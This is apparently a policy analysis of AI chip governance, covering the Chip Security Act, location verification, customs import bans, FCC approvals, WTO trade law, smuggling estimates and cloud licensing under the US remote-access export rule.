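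The Act would therefore not require several features proposed in the governance literature, such as offline licenses and caps on high-speed connections, which would hinder what the chip can do. Participating states could still include such features in a use rule, but they would need their own definition.

The bill was close to passing in early December 2026. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) relayed a report that the Senate's annual defense bill would include it and two other chip bills. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Senate Banking chair's endorsement on 3 December was the last approval the plan needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to attach all three bills. As Faisal describes it, the measure would require "location tracking or inventory monitoring" for advanced chips shipped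 abroad, so a company could apparently comply by counting its chips instead of tracking their location.

### What location verification can do so far

Location verification by timed signals needs attestation, because the server must confirm which chip is replying. It also needs servers close to the data centers, because each millisecond between a server's signal and the chip's reply allows for up to 100 kilometres of distance. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the method is accurate to within 50 miles (80 kilometres). For that accuracy, the reply must arrive within 0.8 milliseconds, including the time the chip takes to sign it.

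Telling countries apart is often much easier. If a chip that is supposed to be in Johor, in southern Malaysia, answers a server there in five milliseconds, it is at most 500 kilometres from the server. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow reply proves less, because a busy network could also cause it.

Researchers have made the method work on H100s, using servers rented from Google's cloud, according to Transformer. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimates that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Its researchers think the firmware update might cost less than $1 million and the system could be ready in as little as six months. These sums are small compared with the price of the chips. The tests show that the method works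 when a chip's owner cooperates, but there is much less evidence on whether it works when the owner doesn't.

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that does some of this. It lets customers monitor their chips across several data centers and could show which country the chips are in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia plans to require cloud companies outside the United States to use the software, and Faisal reports that it can track processors for US government audits.

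A use rule would rely less on location checks than an export control does, because the regulator already knows the operator's address and can go there. The checks would mainly show that a chip registered to one data center had not moved abroad, or that the chip responding to a challenge was not in another country.

### The dispute over feasibility and security

Industry groups have fought the Chip Security Act since 2025. In July of that year, Transformer reports, the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and others wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee about the bill's "burdensome" tracking requirements. They asked that, before any law passed, feasibility and standards be fully reviewed and the technology be proven at global scale. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this a trap, because companies that refuse to deploy the technology can then cite the lack of deployment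 as evidence against it. Both positions have some merit. Nobody has run location checks on millions of chips whose owners might want to defeat them, and that won't change until a government or a large chipmaker decides to start.

The companies' objection is stronger for data centers with no outside connection, because chips there cannot respond to a remote server. The Act avoids this problem by accepting audits. Under a use rule that required working features, an inspector could carry a device into the building and challenge the chips there. This would be slower than a remote check, but it would also confirm where the chips are.

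Critics go beyond Nvidia's warning about backdoors and compare the Act to the Clipper Chip, a US encryption device of the 1990s with built-in police access, which the government abandoned after a backlash. The Action Fund replies that timed signals need only a software update that the chip's owner controls, and that the software could not read a customer's data or shut down a chip. This is a good answer for simple location checks, but it would not cover a use rule that required remote limits. Such a rule would give an outside party real power over the chip, and an attacker who stole a signing key could disable many data centers at once.

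The Action Fund also overstates what the Act rules out. It says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause it quotes only establishes that the bill does not require them. It also says companies would keep the location data and tell the government only about evidence of diversion or tampering. But the committee's text would let the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip, as Rehman notes with approval.

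If foreign buyers distrust tracked chips, they may turn to Huawei. The Action Fund thinks tracking is more likely to increase US sales, because the US could safely sell more chips to more countries if it could check where they went. Under a use rule, buyers in participating states could not avoid the features by choosing Huawei. Huizenga's waiver addresses the same problem by relaxing the requirement for US companies when foreign chips without the features are plentiful.

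Nvidia's position is unclear. Its co-founder Jensen Huang said in 2025 that there was no evidence of chip diversion, but he acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. The Action Fund quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location checks are "technically feasible to develop". Representative Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia had privately given assurance that it could do the tracking. According to Newsroom America, the magazine considered this to go further than anything Nvidia had said publicly. Foster is a former particle physicist who has designed chips, so he is unlikely to have misunderstood the technical discussion, but he is also a cosponsor of the bill. He said he did not ask why Nvidia wasn't adopting such tools voluntarily.

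The Action Fund's quotation and Foster's account both concern whether Nvidia can build the checks. Neither shows how well the checks would withstand an owner determined to defeat them, which a laboratory would have to establish before approving a chip model.

Foster wants to go further than the Chip Security Act. He told the magazine that he would introduce a bill in 2027 requiring licenses to operate advanced GPUs, with a check before a chip could connect. In 2025 he described a similar plan to Reuters, in which chips would not start up without a proper license under export controls. A license to operate is much closer to a rule on chip use than anything in the Act. But a chip built without the license check would start up anyway, so Foster's bill would also need to forbid operators from running such chips.

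## Could customs keep unapproved chips out?

Besides forbidding operators to run unapproved chips, a government could ban imports of accelerators above the performance threshold unless the importer proves that they are approved. Customs services already enforce similar bans on unsafe toys and untested radio equipment. A ban on accelerators would be harder to enforce, because an unapproved one can look just like an approved one, and both usually arrive inside a server.

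### From tariff code to seizure

Importers must give customs a tariff code for everything they bring in, and most countries share the first six digits. An accelerator's code depends on how much hardware surrounds it:

| What arrives | Usual code | What else has the same code |
|---|---|---|
| A packaged chip without a board | 8542.31 | Processors for phones, cars and appliances |
| A board carrying accelerators | 8473.30, sometimes 8471.80 | Motherboards, memory modules and other computer parts |
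| A complete server | 8471.50 | Ordinary servers and desktop computers without screens |

A ban would have to list all of these codes. The tariff that the United States put on some AI chips in January 2026 covers only 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30, according to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products*. An import ban limited to those three codes would let a company bring in bare chips and mount them on boards locally.

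The codes are also too broad to identify an accelerator, so customs needs a further declaration. For the January tariff, importers choose from nine extra codes. One is for chips subject to the tariff, one is for goods outside its performance limits, and seven are for exempt uses. An importer of office servers can use the second code to declare that the servers contain no chips within those limits. An import ban might need only three extra codes, for goods with no accelerator above the threshold, for approved accelerators, and for samples for laboratory testing.

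Suppose a company declares 64 servers with eight approved accelerators each. It would file 512 serial numbers, the certificates for those chips, and the address of the data center that will run them. The customs computer would check the serial numbers against the chip register and hold the shipment if any number was missing, belonged to a different model, or was already recorded as imported.

Customs officers can't open every shipment, so they would choose by risk, which might mean inspecting shipments from new importers or those with suspiciously low declared values. Suppose a smuggler splits 1,000 unapproved chips into 25 shipments and declares them all as ordinary servers. If officers open 2% of shipments at random, they have about a 40% chance of opening at least one of the 25. If warning signs lead them to open 20% of shipments like these, the chance is over 99%. The smuggler could send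 all 1,000 chips in one shipment and face only a 20% chance of inspection, but would then risk losing all of them at once.

Customs officers who open a box still have to identify the chips inside, and they can only be certain if someone powers up the server and requests an attestation, which a cargo shed isn't equipped for. Customs could send a few servers to a laboratory and hold the rest of the shipment until the results came back. If the chips failed, officers could let an importer who had declared them accurately return them to the seller. They should seize falsely declared chips, because a smuggler who gets them back can try another port.

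### Small, valuable and easy to relabel

An H100 on a plug-in card is about 27 centimetres long and costs roughly $25,000 or more, so a suitcase could hold $250,000 worth of them. Large quantities are only slightly easier to notice. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so 10,000 of the chips in their servers weigh about 160 tonnes, which two large cargo planes could carry. An X-ray of a crate would show boards and heat sinks but not the chips' model or firmware.

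Labels are a weak check too. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s that a smuggling network had exported or tried to export. Workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company, "SANDKYAN". Relabeling would also work for bringing unapproved chips into a country.

An import ban also can't stop chips that never cross a border. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (CNAS, 2026) estimates that Chinese factories would make accelerators equivalent to about 390,000 H200s in 2026, though this is the average of two estimates that were far apart. If China joined the scheme, none of those chips would pass through its customs. The US government says the United States fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs, so an American ban would catch much more. But TSMC now makes some of Nvidia's silicon in Arizona,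 and those dies come back as imports only if they go to Taiwan for packaging. Subsidies for domestic chip plants therefore shrink the share of chips that an import ban could reach.

### The FCC's approval system

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) already runs an approval system for imported electronics. *Covered List Roundup* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that virtually every product that emits radio energy, even unintentionally, needs FCC authorization. Nobody may import or sell the product without it. For many devices, a laboratory tests a model and the FCC gives it an ID number, which customs and buyers can look up. This system is close to what an approved list of AI chips would need.

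The FCC also keeps a Covered List of equipment that other agencies have judged an unacceptable risk to national security. Since 2022 it has refused to authorize listed equipment. At first the ban applied to new models from five Chinese companies (Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua), according to Reuters' *US bans imports of more Chinese technology goods* (2026). In June 2026 the FCC extended it to older models approved before the 2022 rules. The extension took effect on 16 July but did not affect equipment that customers had already bought, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Import Ban Expanded by FCC*.

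The FCC has also begun to restrict products based on their components. An FCC rule (2025) bars devices that contain a modular transmitter (a ready-made radio part) from a listed company. *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026) extended this in July 2026 to any "logic-bearing" part. The extension took effect on 13 October, and later that month the FCC barred two products because they contained parts from HiSilicon, Huawei's chip subsidiary.

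HiSilicon also designs the Ascend accelerators, but the new rule may not cover a server full of them. The rule applies only if the FCC would have refused the listed company authorization for the finished product, and Wiley describes Huawei's entry as covering telecommunications equipment. Importers also have no central list of companies whose parts trigger the ban. The FCC is considering whether to require a detailed parts list for each product, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The FAR Council rejected a similar idea for federal purchases because of the cost. The burden would be lighter for AI chips, since a server contains only a few accelerators and they are its most expensive parts.

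Since December 2025 the Covered List has also included whole categories of foreign-made goods, whoever makes them. The FCC added drones that month (FCC, 2026), routers in March 2026 (Inside Global Tech, *FCC Adds Routers Produced in a Foreign Country to Its Covered List*, 2026), and power inverters and advanced robots on 28 July. Makers can apply for an exemption, but they must commit to moving production to the United States. The inverter ban proved too broad, and the FCC narrowed it within a month, according to *FCC Narrows Covered List Restrictions on Foreign Power Inverters* (Casper, 2026).

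A legal duty to get approval before import doesn't keep unapproved goods out by itself. The FCC says that its work with online marketplaces led them to remove over 4 million unauthorized devices. There are far fewer data center operators to watch, though, and most don't buy accelerators through online marketplaces.

### Testing and taxing H200s

The United States set a second precedent in January 2026, when it agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. Under a BIS rule in the Federal Register (2026), exporters can apply to sell chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Exports of each chip may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped to American customers, measured by total TPP. CNAS estimated that the rule would let China buy the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s.

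Before a shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips are no faster than the application states. The laboratory tests a sample from each batch, measuring TPP, memory bandwidth, the speed of connections to other chips and the amount of memory in the package. It must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the sale, and BIS can disqualify it at any time.

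The United States charges a 25% tariff on the chips when they arrive for testing. The order that imposed it, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), rules out the refund that importers can often claim when they re-export goods. CNAS explains that the government in effect collects a 25% fee on exports to China without imposing an export tax, which the US Constitution forbids.

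The tariff applies to two narrow ranges of performance. One covers chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 falls inside this range. The H100 has almost the same TPP, but its bandwidth of about 3,350 gigabytes per second puts it outside. The other range covers AMD's MI325X. So customs can apply a rule to specific accelerators without naming a company or country, but a maker could escape such narrow limits by changing its chip slightly.

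The tariff exempts chips for US data centers, research, repairs, startups, public bodies, and consumer or industrial products outside data centers. The order defines a US data center as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. Under that definition, chips for a 50-megawatt facility would be subject to the tariff unless another exemption applied. Customs can't confirm any of these uses at the port. Older US tariff provisions deal with this by giving importers up to three years to prove how they used the goods. A ban that exempted chips for university research would need similar follow-up, in case the chips ended up in a commercial data center.

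The use of independent laboratories to check H200 exports has had little practical testing. In July 2026 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that exports of H200s had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The laboratories check speed, and testing a sample works reasonably well for that because chips of one model are much alike. Governance features can differ from chip to chip, so customs could borrow the rules on independent laboratories for an import ban, but it would also need a certificate for each chip.

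### What smuggling figures show

The figures on chip smuggling come from the opposite problem, where the exporting country wants to stop the trade and the buyer's country may not. The estimate of more than 450,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 is about 56,000 every three months. Outlook Business' *China Tightens the Screws on Nvidia's AI Chips Import* mentions reports of $1 billion worth of smuggled AI chips, a figure the *Financial Times* published in 2025 as a minimum for a period of about three months. At $25,000 to $50,000 a chip, $1 billion would buy 20,000 to 40,000 chips. The two estimates are reasonably close, but both could be far from the true number because smugglers don't report their sales.

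An average of 225,000 chips a year is about 1% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide. But by CNAS's comparison, 225,000 chips as fast as an H200 would have about half the capacity of the world's largest AI data center at the end of 2025. An import ban that stopped 99% of unapproved chips could still let in enough for a very large cluster.

Fewer chips might get past a participating state's import ban than have got past American export controls. For most of the period, Chinese customs had few measures to stop Nvidia's chips from entering, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Wccftech's *China Escalates Crackdown on NVIDIA AI Chips, Intensifying Customs Inspections*. A smuggler had to deceive American officials and perhaps those of a transit country, but could then sell the chips fairly openly in China. Under an import ban, the destination's own customs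 officers and data center inspectors would also be looking for the chips.

China offers some evidence of what happens when the destination country enforces import controls. In autumn 2025 it sent customs officials to major ports to check chip shipments, first for the H20 and another Nvidia chip made for China. It then widened the checks to all advanced chips that breached US export limits, according to The Standard's *China tightens checks on Nvidia AI chips at major ports FT reports*. In January 2026 customs reportedly told shipping agents that H200s could not enter. Each purchase also needed approval from China's main economic planning agency, and for months almost nothing got through.

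By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, while Nvidia was reportedly holding around 500,000 built largely for Chinese customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. So a determined government can nearly halt the lawful trade in a chip, even when its own companies badly want to buy it. Lawful sales are the easiest to halt, because the shipments are labeled accurately and the seller doesn't want to offend the government. There is much less evidence that the port checks stopped smugglers. IDC's estimate that Nvidia still had 34% of Chinese accelerator shipments in the first half of 2026 suggests that many chips came in some other way.

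Smugglers would also have less to gain under a use rule. A Chinese company that wants an Nvidia chip more advanced than the H200 often has no legal way to buy one, so it will pay well above the normal price. In a participating state, most companies could buy an approved chip of the same speed. Smugglers could sell only to operators who wanted to avoid the governance features, unless approved chips were so scarce that other operators bought smuggled ones too.

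### Would the ban survive trade law?

A country left outside the scheme could complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Article I of the WTO's main treaty on goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), requires a member to treat similar goods from all other members alike. Article III requires it to treat imports no worse than similar domestic goods, including in rules about their "use". Article XI forbids most bans and quotas on imports. A second WTO treaty, the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, allows mandatory product standards for legitimate aims such as national security, as long as they restrict trade no more than necessary.

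A ban on chips from named countries would conflict with GATT Articles I and XI. A feature requirement for all chips has a much better chance of complying because of a note to Article III. Under that note, a rule that applies to domestic and imported goods alike counts as a domestic rule even when customs enforces it at the border, so Article XI doesn't apply. France relied partly on this argument to defend its asbestos ban against a challenge from Canada, and the ban survived in 2001. An import ban on unapproved chips would therefore be legally safer if a rule on chip use already applied to domestic chips.

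| WTO rule | Ban by country of origin | Same features required of all chips |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment of trading partners | Breach | Probably complies, if makers everywhere can qualify |
| Equal treatment of imports and domestic goods | Breach if similar domestic chips stay legal | Probably complies, if domestic chips face the same limits |
| No import bans | Breach | Doesn't apply if customs is enforcing a domestic rule |
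| Product standards no stricter than necessary | Probably doesn't apply | Applies, and would be the main dispute |
| Security exception | Main defense | Fallback |

The import rule would have to match the use rule closely. The use rule lets companies own and sell unapproved chips, so if customs refused every one, a domestic maker could sell chips that its foreign competitors couldn't import. Lawmakers could avoid this by banning domestic sales as well, or by having customs refuse only chips bound for data centers.

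Equal wording doesn't guarantee equal treatment, either. The United States banned flavored cigarettes in 2009 but exempted menthol ones, most of which came from American factories. Indonesia, which exported clove cigarettes, won its case against the United States in 2012. A chip rule would face a similar complaint if only Nvidia could meet the standard, or if approved laboratories refused Chinese products. The FCC moved in that direction in October 2026, when it voted to block Chinese laboratories from testing equipment for the US market (Neenan 2026, *FCC Votes to Block Chinese Labs from Testing U.S. Equipment*). The treaty on technical barriers favors standards that describe what a product must do over those that prescribe a design, so a rule that asked for proof of identity and location would be safer than one that required a particular company's firmware.

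A complaining country could also argue that inspections would achieve the same aim with less harm to trade. The draft treaty on superintelligence would support this argument because it relies on such inspections at large data centers. The participating state would need evidence that inspectors alone would miss too much. An agreed international standard would help the participating state because, under WTO rules, a requirement based on such a standard is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

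If a rule broke one of these obligations, the government could defend it under GATT's exceptions. The general exceptions cover measures necessary to protect human life, among other aims, provided that the measures don't discriminate arbitrarily. No WTO panel has decided whether the risks of advanced AI would qualify. The security exception covers what a government "considers necessary" for its essential security, but only in certain circumstances, such as war or another emergency in international relations. The United States argues that each government can decide for itself whether the exception applies. A WTO panel rejected that view in 2019 in a dispute over goods in transit from Ukraine, though it still ruled for Russia. In 2022, other panels rejected the United States' security defense of its steel and aluminum tariffs.

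Governments sometimes restrict imports without being sure it's legal. Global Trade Alert's *FCC prohibits importation and marketing of previously authorised covered communications equipment* (2026) rates the FCC's June ban "certainly harmful", the database's label for measures that almost certainly discriminate against foreign businesses, but the rating has no legal force. China's H200 restrictions may be harder to challenge because it imposed them through customs instructions and informal guidance instead of a published ban. The WTO's appeals body has lacked enough judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses can appeal and keep the ruling from becoming final, as the United States did over steel. For a large country, retaliation by its trading partners is probably a greater risk than a final WTO ruling.

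## Could cloud licensing exclude unapproved chips?

An import ban doesn't stop companies from renting accelerators in other countries through a cloud provider. Even if a participating state kept every unapproved chip off its territory, its companies could still train models on 10,000 of them in a neighboring country. Licensing companies that sell computing could close part of this gap, because a government can set conditions on a sale even when the machines are abroad.

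Since 19 November 2026, a data center outside the United States may need a US license if it rents a large amount of computing to Chinese companies. This rule is the closest working model for a cloud license, although it depends on who the customers are and not on whether the chips have governance features.

### What a license would require

A participating state could require a license from any company that rents out more than a certain amount of accelerator computing. The company would have to register the model, serial number and location of each accelerator above the performance threshold. It would be allowed to rent out only approved chips, and would repeat the attestation checks at set intervals to show that the chips' governance features still worked.

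The regulator could also compare the register with the company's sales. A thousand chips can supply at most 24,000 chip-hours a day, so a company that registers 1,000 chips and bills customers for 30,000 chip-hours a day must be using at least 250 unregistered ones. A careful company could still evade this check, because rented chips are idle some of the time. If its chips are busy 70% of the time, it could register 1,000, run about 1,430, and bill for no more than 24,000 chip-hours a day. Inspectors would have to find the extra 430 in the building.

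A license would need to make cloud companies identify their large customers, even though a chip's features don't depend on who rents it. The main purpose would be to find resellers, which would need their own licenses. A customer that rents 5,000 chips might be training a model, or it might be selling the time to others under its own name. The regulator could also ask these customers what they had rented and compare their answers with the provider's records.

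Cloud companies also rent capacity from each other when they run short. Microsoft has rented a lot of capacity from CoreWeave, a smaller company. A licensed company could use only approved chips in its own data centers and rent unapproved ones elsewhere to meet the rest of its demand. The license should therefore cover all the computing the company sells, and require the company to refuse capacity from any supplier that can't provide the same serial numbers and attestations. Customers could request attestations too, but a dishonest provider could give approved chips to the customers who check and unapproved ones to everyone else.

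The US government has some experience of approving whole data centers instead of individual shipments. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) let data centers in certain countries apply for approval in advance and then receive chips without a separate license for each export. Applicants had to provide information about their security and customers. This approval was optional, and data centers sought it because it made chips easier to buy. A cloud license would be compulsory, so the government would also have to enforce it on companies that would rather not apply.

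### Foreign sellers and domestic buyers

If only domestic cloud companies needed a license, they would lose business to foreign ones that rented out cheaper unapproved chips. A participating state would therefore have to require a license from anyone who sells computing to customers in its territory. Governments already regulate some foreign services this way. For instance, the European Union's data protection law applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, and many of those companies must appoint a representative there. A participating state could likewise require a foreign cloud company to appoint a representative, submit its chip register and let inspectors visit its data centers.

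A large cloud company with customers in many participating states would have a strong reason to comply, but a small one with no staff or property in those states could ignore the license, and the regulator would struggle to collect a fine. The government could instead forbid companies on its territory to rent computing from unlicensed sellers.

Suppose France has joined the scheme, and a developer in Paris rents 5,000 chips from a cloud company in a country that has not. If the law requires sellers to be licensed, the company is in breach, but France can't easily punish it. France could fine the developer under a law that restricts buyers. Such a restriction would work fairly well for large developers, because there are few of them and a contract for 5,000 chips is hard to hide from an auditor. It would work badly for small customers, who can't examine a provider's hardware. A sensible law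 might license every seller above a certain size and restrict only the largest buyers.

The Paris developer could still try to avoid the rule by having a subsidiary in another country sign the contract. To prevent this, lawmakers would have to count the computing the whole corporate group rents. The US government had the same problem with foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, and it now looks at where a customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters.

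### The US rule on remote access

For years, US export rules restricted the sale of chips but not their rental. BIS advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that its rules did not cover providing computing through the cloud, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. In November 2023, BIS began requiring a license for advanced chips going to companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries, even if the chips were for a data center elsewhere. Doubts later arose about whether this requirement still applied, and BIS settled them in 2026, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026). But a Malaysian company could still buy the chips and rent them to the same Chinese companies.

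BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes much of this gap. The rule adds section 744.24 to the US export regulations. This section requires exporters to get a license before sending advanced AI chips to a data center that they know will provide a "significant" amount of computing to certain companies. It covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China, Russia or Iran. BIS decides on applications case by case.

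Under section 744.24, whether a data center needs a license depends on where its customers are based, so a data center in Norway could need one. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) misleadingly describes the new restrictions as applying to data centers in embargoed countries.

#### The threshold

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, puts the threshold for "significant" computing at a combined TPP of 12 million. About 760 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,800), or 95 servers with eight each, would reach it, as would about 325 of Google's faster Ironwood TPUs.

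A cluster just under the threshold is still useful. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, with about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. On 760 of those chips, the same training would take about five months. Leading developers use far larger clusters, so the threshold would slow a Chinese company down a lot but wouldn't stop it from training models.

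The threshold also applies to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose a Malaysian operator rents a Chinese company 400 H100s at each of two sites. Each site has a TPP of about 6.3 million, which is below the threshold. If the sites are linked, their combined TPP is about 12.6 million and the operator needs a license.

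A customer could apparently avoid this by using unrelated providers. If it rented 700 H100s from each of ten companies with separate data centers, it would have 7,000 in total and none of the ten would cross the threshold. Training one model across ten separate sites is difficult, but running a finished model across them is much easier.

How the rule treats several small customers at one data center is less clear. BIS refers in its introduction to computing for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". Ten unrelated Chinese customers with 100 H100s each would exceed the threshold if the operator had to add them together, but each would be far below it if counted separately. Industry may well ask about this before the comment period ends on 19 January 2027.

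#### After the chips arrive

The rule still applies after delivery. If a data center begins to serve Chinese companies above the threshold a year after buying its chips, the owner or operator must get a license, even if it played no part in the original sale. The duty under a use rule would also continue after delivery.

Data centers that provided this much computing to such companies before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". Losing access to new chips could be a more serious threat than a fine to an operator that replaces its chips every few years.

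The exporter's duty depends on what it knows, but BIS expects chip exporters and data centers to investigate their customers, including who owns or controls them indirectly. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so ignoring warning signs is no defense. Companies also can't avoid the rules by building the chips into foreign products. Export rules often exempt foreign-made products that contain only a small share of American parts, but Morrison Foerster notes that this exemption doesn't apply here.

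One large exemption covers "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for shoppers or videos for social media users. BIS argues that they don't pose the same threat to national security. But the same accelerators can run a recommender system and train a language model on the same day. An operator that relies on the exemption has to know what its customer is doing with the chips, which is much harder to check than where the customer's parent company is based.

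#### Five countries and unapproved designers

The rule also requires a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS thinks chips are more likely than usual to be diverted from those countries. This applies whoever the data center's customers are. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the seller files certain reports. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data center in Johor without a license, while a Malaysian competitor there must apply for one. A cloud license that favored domestic companies this openly would invite complaints from trading partners.

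Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), fabs and packaging plants must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip until they have evidence that it isn't. According to an April update (BIS, 2026), they could overcome this presumption by relying on a designer or packaging company that BIS had approved, or on a designer that met the criteria to count as "authorized". The November rule also removes some of these options when the designer or its parent is in a country to which AI chip exports need a license.

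A use rule could include the same presumption by requiring cloud companies to treat every accelerator as unapproved until they had proof of approval. A missing certificate would then be enough to keep a chip out of service, and inspectors would not first have to show that the chip lacked the required features.

### What a cloud license could borrow

BIS has written a rule that still applies to a chip once it is in a foreign data center and depends on how the operator uses it years later. This answers one objection to a use rule, that chip controls can only work at the moment of sale. But the two rules would apply different tests and rely on different powers.

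| | November rule | Cloud license under a use rule |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A large rental to a company from a listed country | A rental of accelerators above the threshold |
| Which chips it covers | Advanced AI chips under US jurisdiction | All chips above the threshold, whoever made them |
| Which data centers it covers | Those outside the United States | Those in participating states, and foreign ones that sell to customers there |
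| How an operator can comply | Get a license, reduce the rental or drop the customer | Rent out only approved chips |
| Where the government gets its power | Control over the chips and the technology behind them | Control over its own territory and market |

Most other countries could copy the American approach only in part, because they have no comparable claim over chips in foreign data centers (last row). They could still refuse a foreign cloud company access to their customers, a threat that is weaker from a small country but strong if many countries make it together.

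The November rule also appears to exclude data centers in the United States. Like the Chip Security Act, section 744.24 doesn't cover chips sold and used inside the country. A use rule, by contrast, would start with domestic data centers.

BIS could fairly easily make governance features a condition of its licenses. It reviews applications case by case, so it could refuse a license unless the data center's chips had working location checks. The data center's customers and hardware would then both have to meet BIS's requirements. The condition still wouldn't apply to operators that need no license, including those that have no Chinese customers and are in countries where BIS doesn't require a license for the chips themselves.

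### Reactions in Asia and Washington

It is too early to know how well operators will comply, since the rule is only a few weeks old and existing services have until February. The first effects have been on investment. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, reports that investors and lenders are reassessing data center projects in Malaysia, some of which depend on demand from Chinese companies. Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centers and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026. Shares in MN Holdings, a Malaysian company tied to the industry, fell by as much as 19% during trading on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). The drop shows that investors were surprised, but it doesn't show how much business Malaysia will lose.

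Neither Malaysia nor Singapore defied the rule. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that data center operators should comply (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). Singapore's government said it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to get around other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, 2026). It was still studying the details. Garekar (2026) warns in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the crackdown could end the region's data center boom.

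These governments had good reasons to cooperate. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter limits on chips. A country that had joined an international use rule would already have agreed to it, so it wouldn't need such a threat to accept the rule, though it might need one to enforce it.

China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). A Singaporean cloud company could be in the same position as users of Ascend chips, facing punishment from the United States if it serves Chinese customers and from China if it drops them. A rule about features would put less pressure on cloud companies to choose between customers, because a Chinese company could rent any approved chip. China might still object to the features,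 as it did in the dispute over the H20.

Some critics in Washington objected to how the government made the rule. BIS (2026) said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The government also issued it as an interim final rule, so it took effect at once and the public could comment only afterward. This stopped companies from rushing chips abroad before a deadline, but nobody outside government had a chance to point out problems with the threshold or the definition of linked data centers beforehand.

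Morrison Foerster raises a more serious legal objection, calling some of BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier data center deployments "contestable". Operators had relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions when they rented computing to Chinese companies. In its guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) also told genuine data center operators that, until further notice, the guidance did not require them to stop using their chips. If the government now treats some of those arrangements as violations, operators may become wary of official reassurances. A participating state that introduced a cloud license would do better to set a clear starting date and specify what happens to existing contracts.

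### Congress, the Commerce Department and Nvidia

Congress may give the Commerce Department clearer authority over remote access. In 2025 Representative Michael Lawler introduced a bill to extend US export controls to companies that use American chips through the cloud. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the House has passed it, but it doesn't appear to have become law. The November rule partly achieves the same aim by regulating the data center's chips. A law covering access itself would be harder for a future administration to undo and could make the rule easier to defend in court. It might also cover rentals from data centers inside the United States.

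US efforts to make cloud companies identify their customers have moved more slowly. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and make sure their foreign resellers did the same. The companies would also have had to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal rested partly on an executive order on AI that President Trump revoked in January 2025, and the Department appears never to have finalized the proposal. The November rule imposes some similar requirements abroad. ABC News reports that data centers serving companies from China and the other listed countries must now identify their end users, so a foreign data center may now have to know more about its Chinese customers than an American one does.

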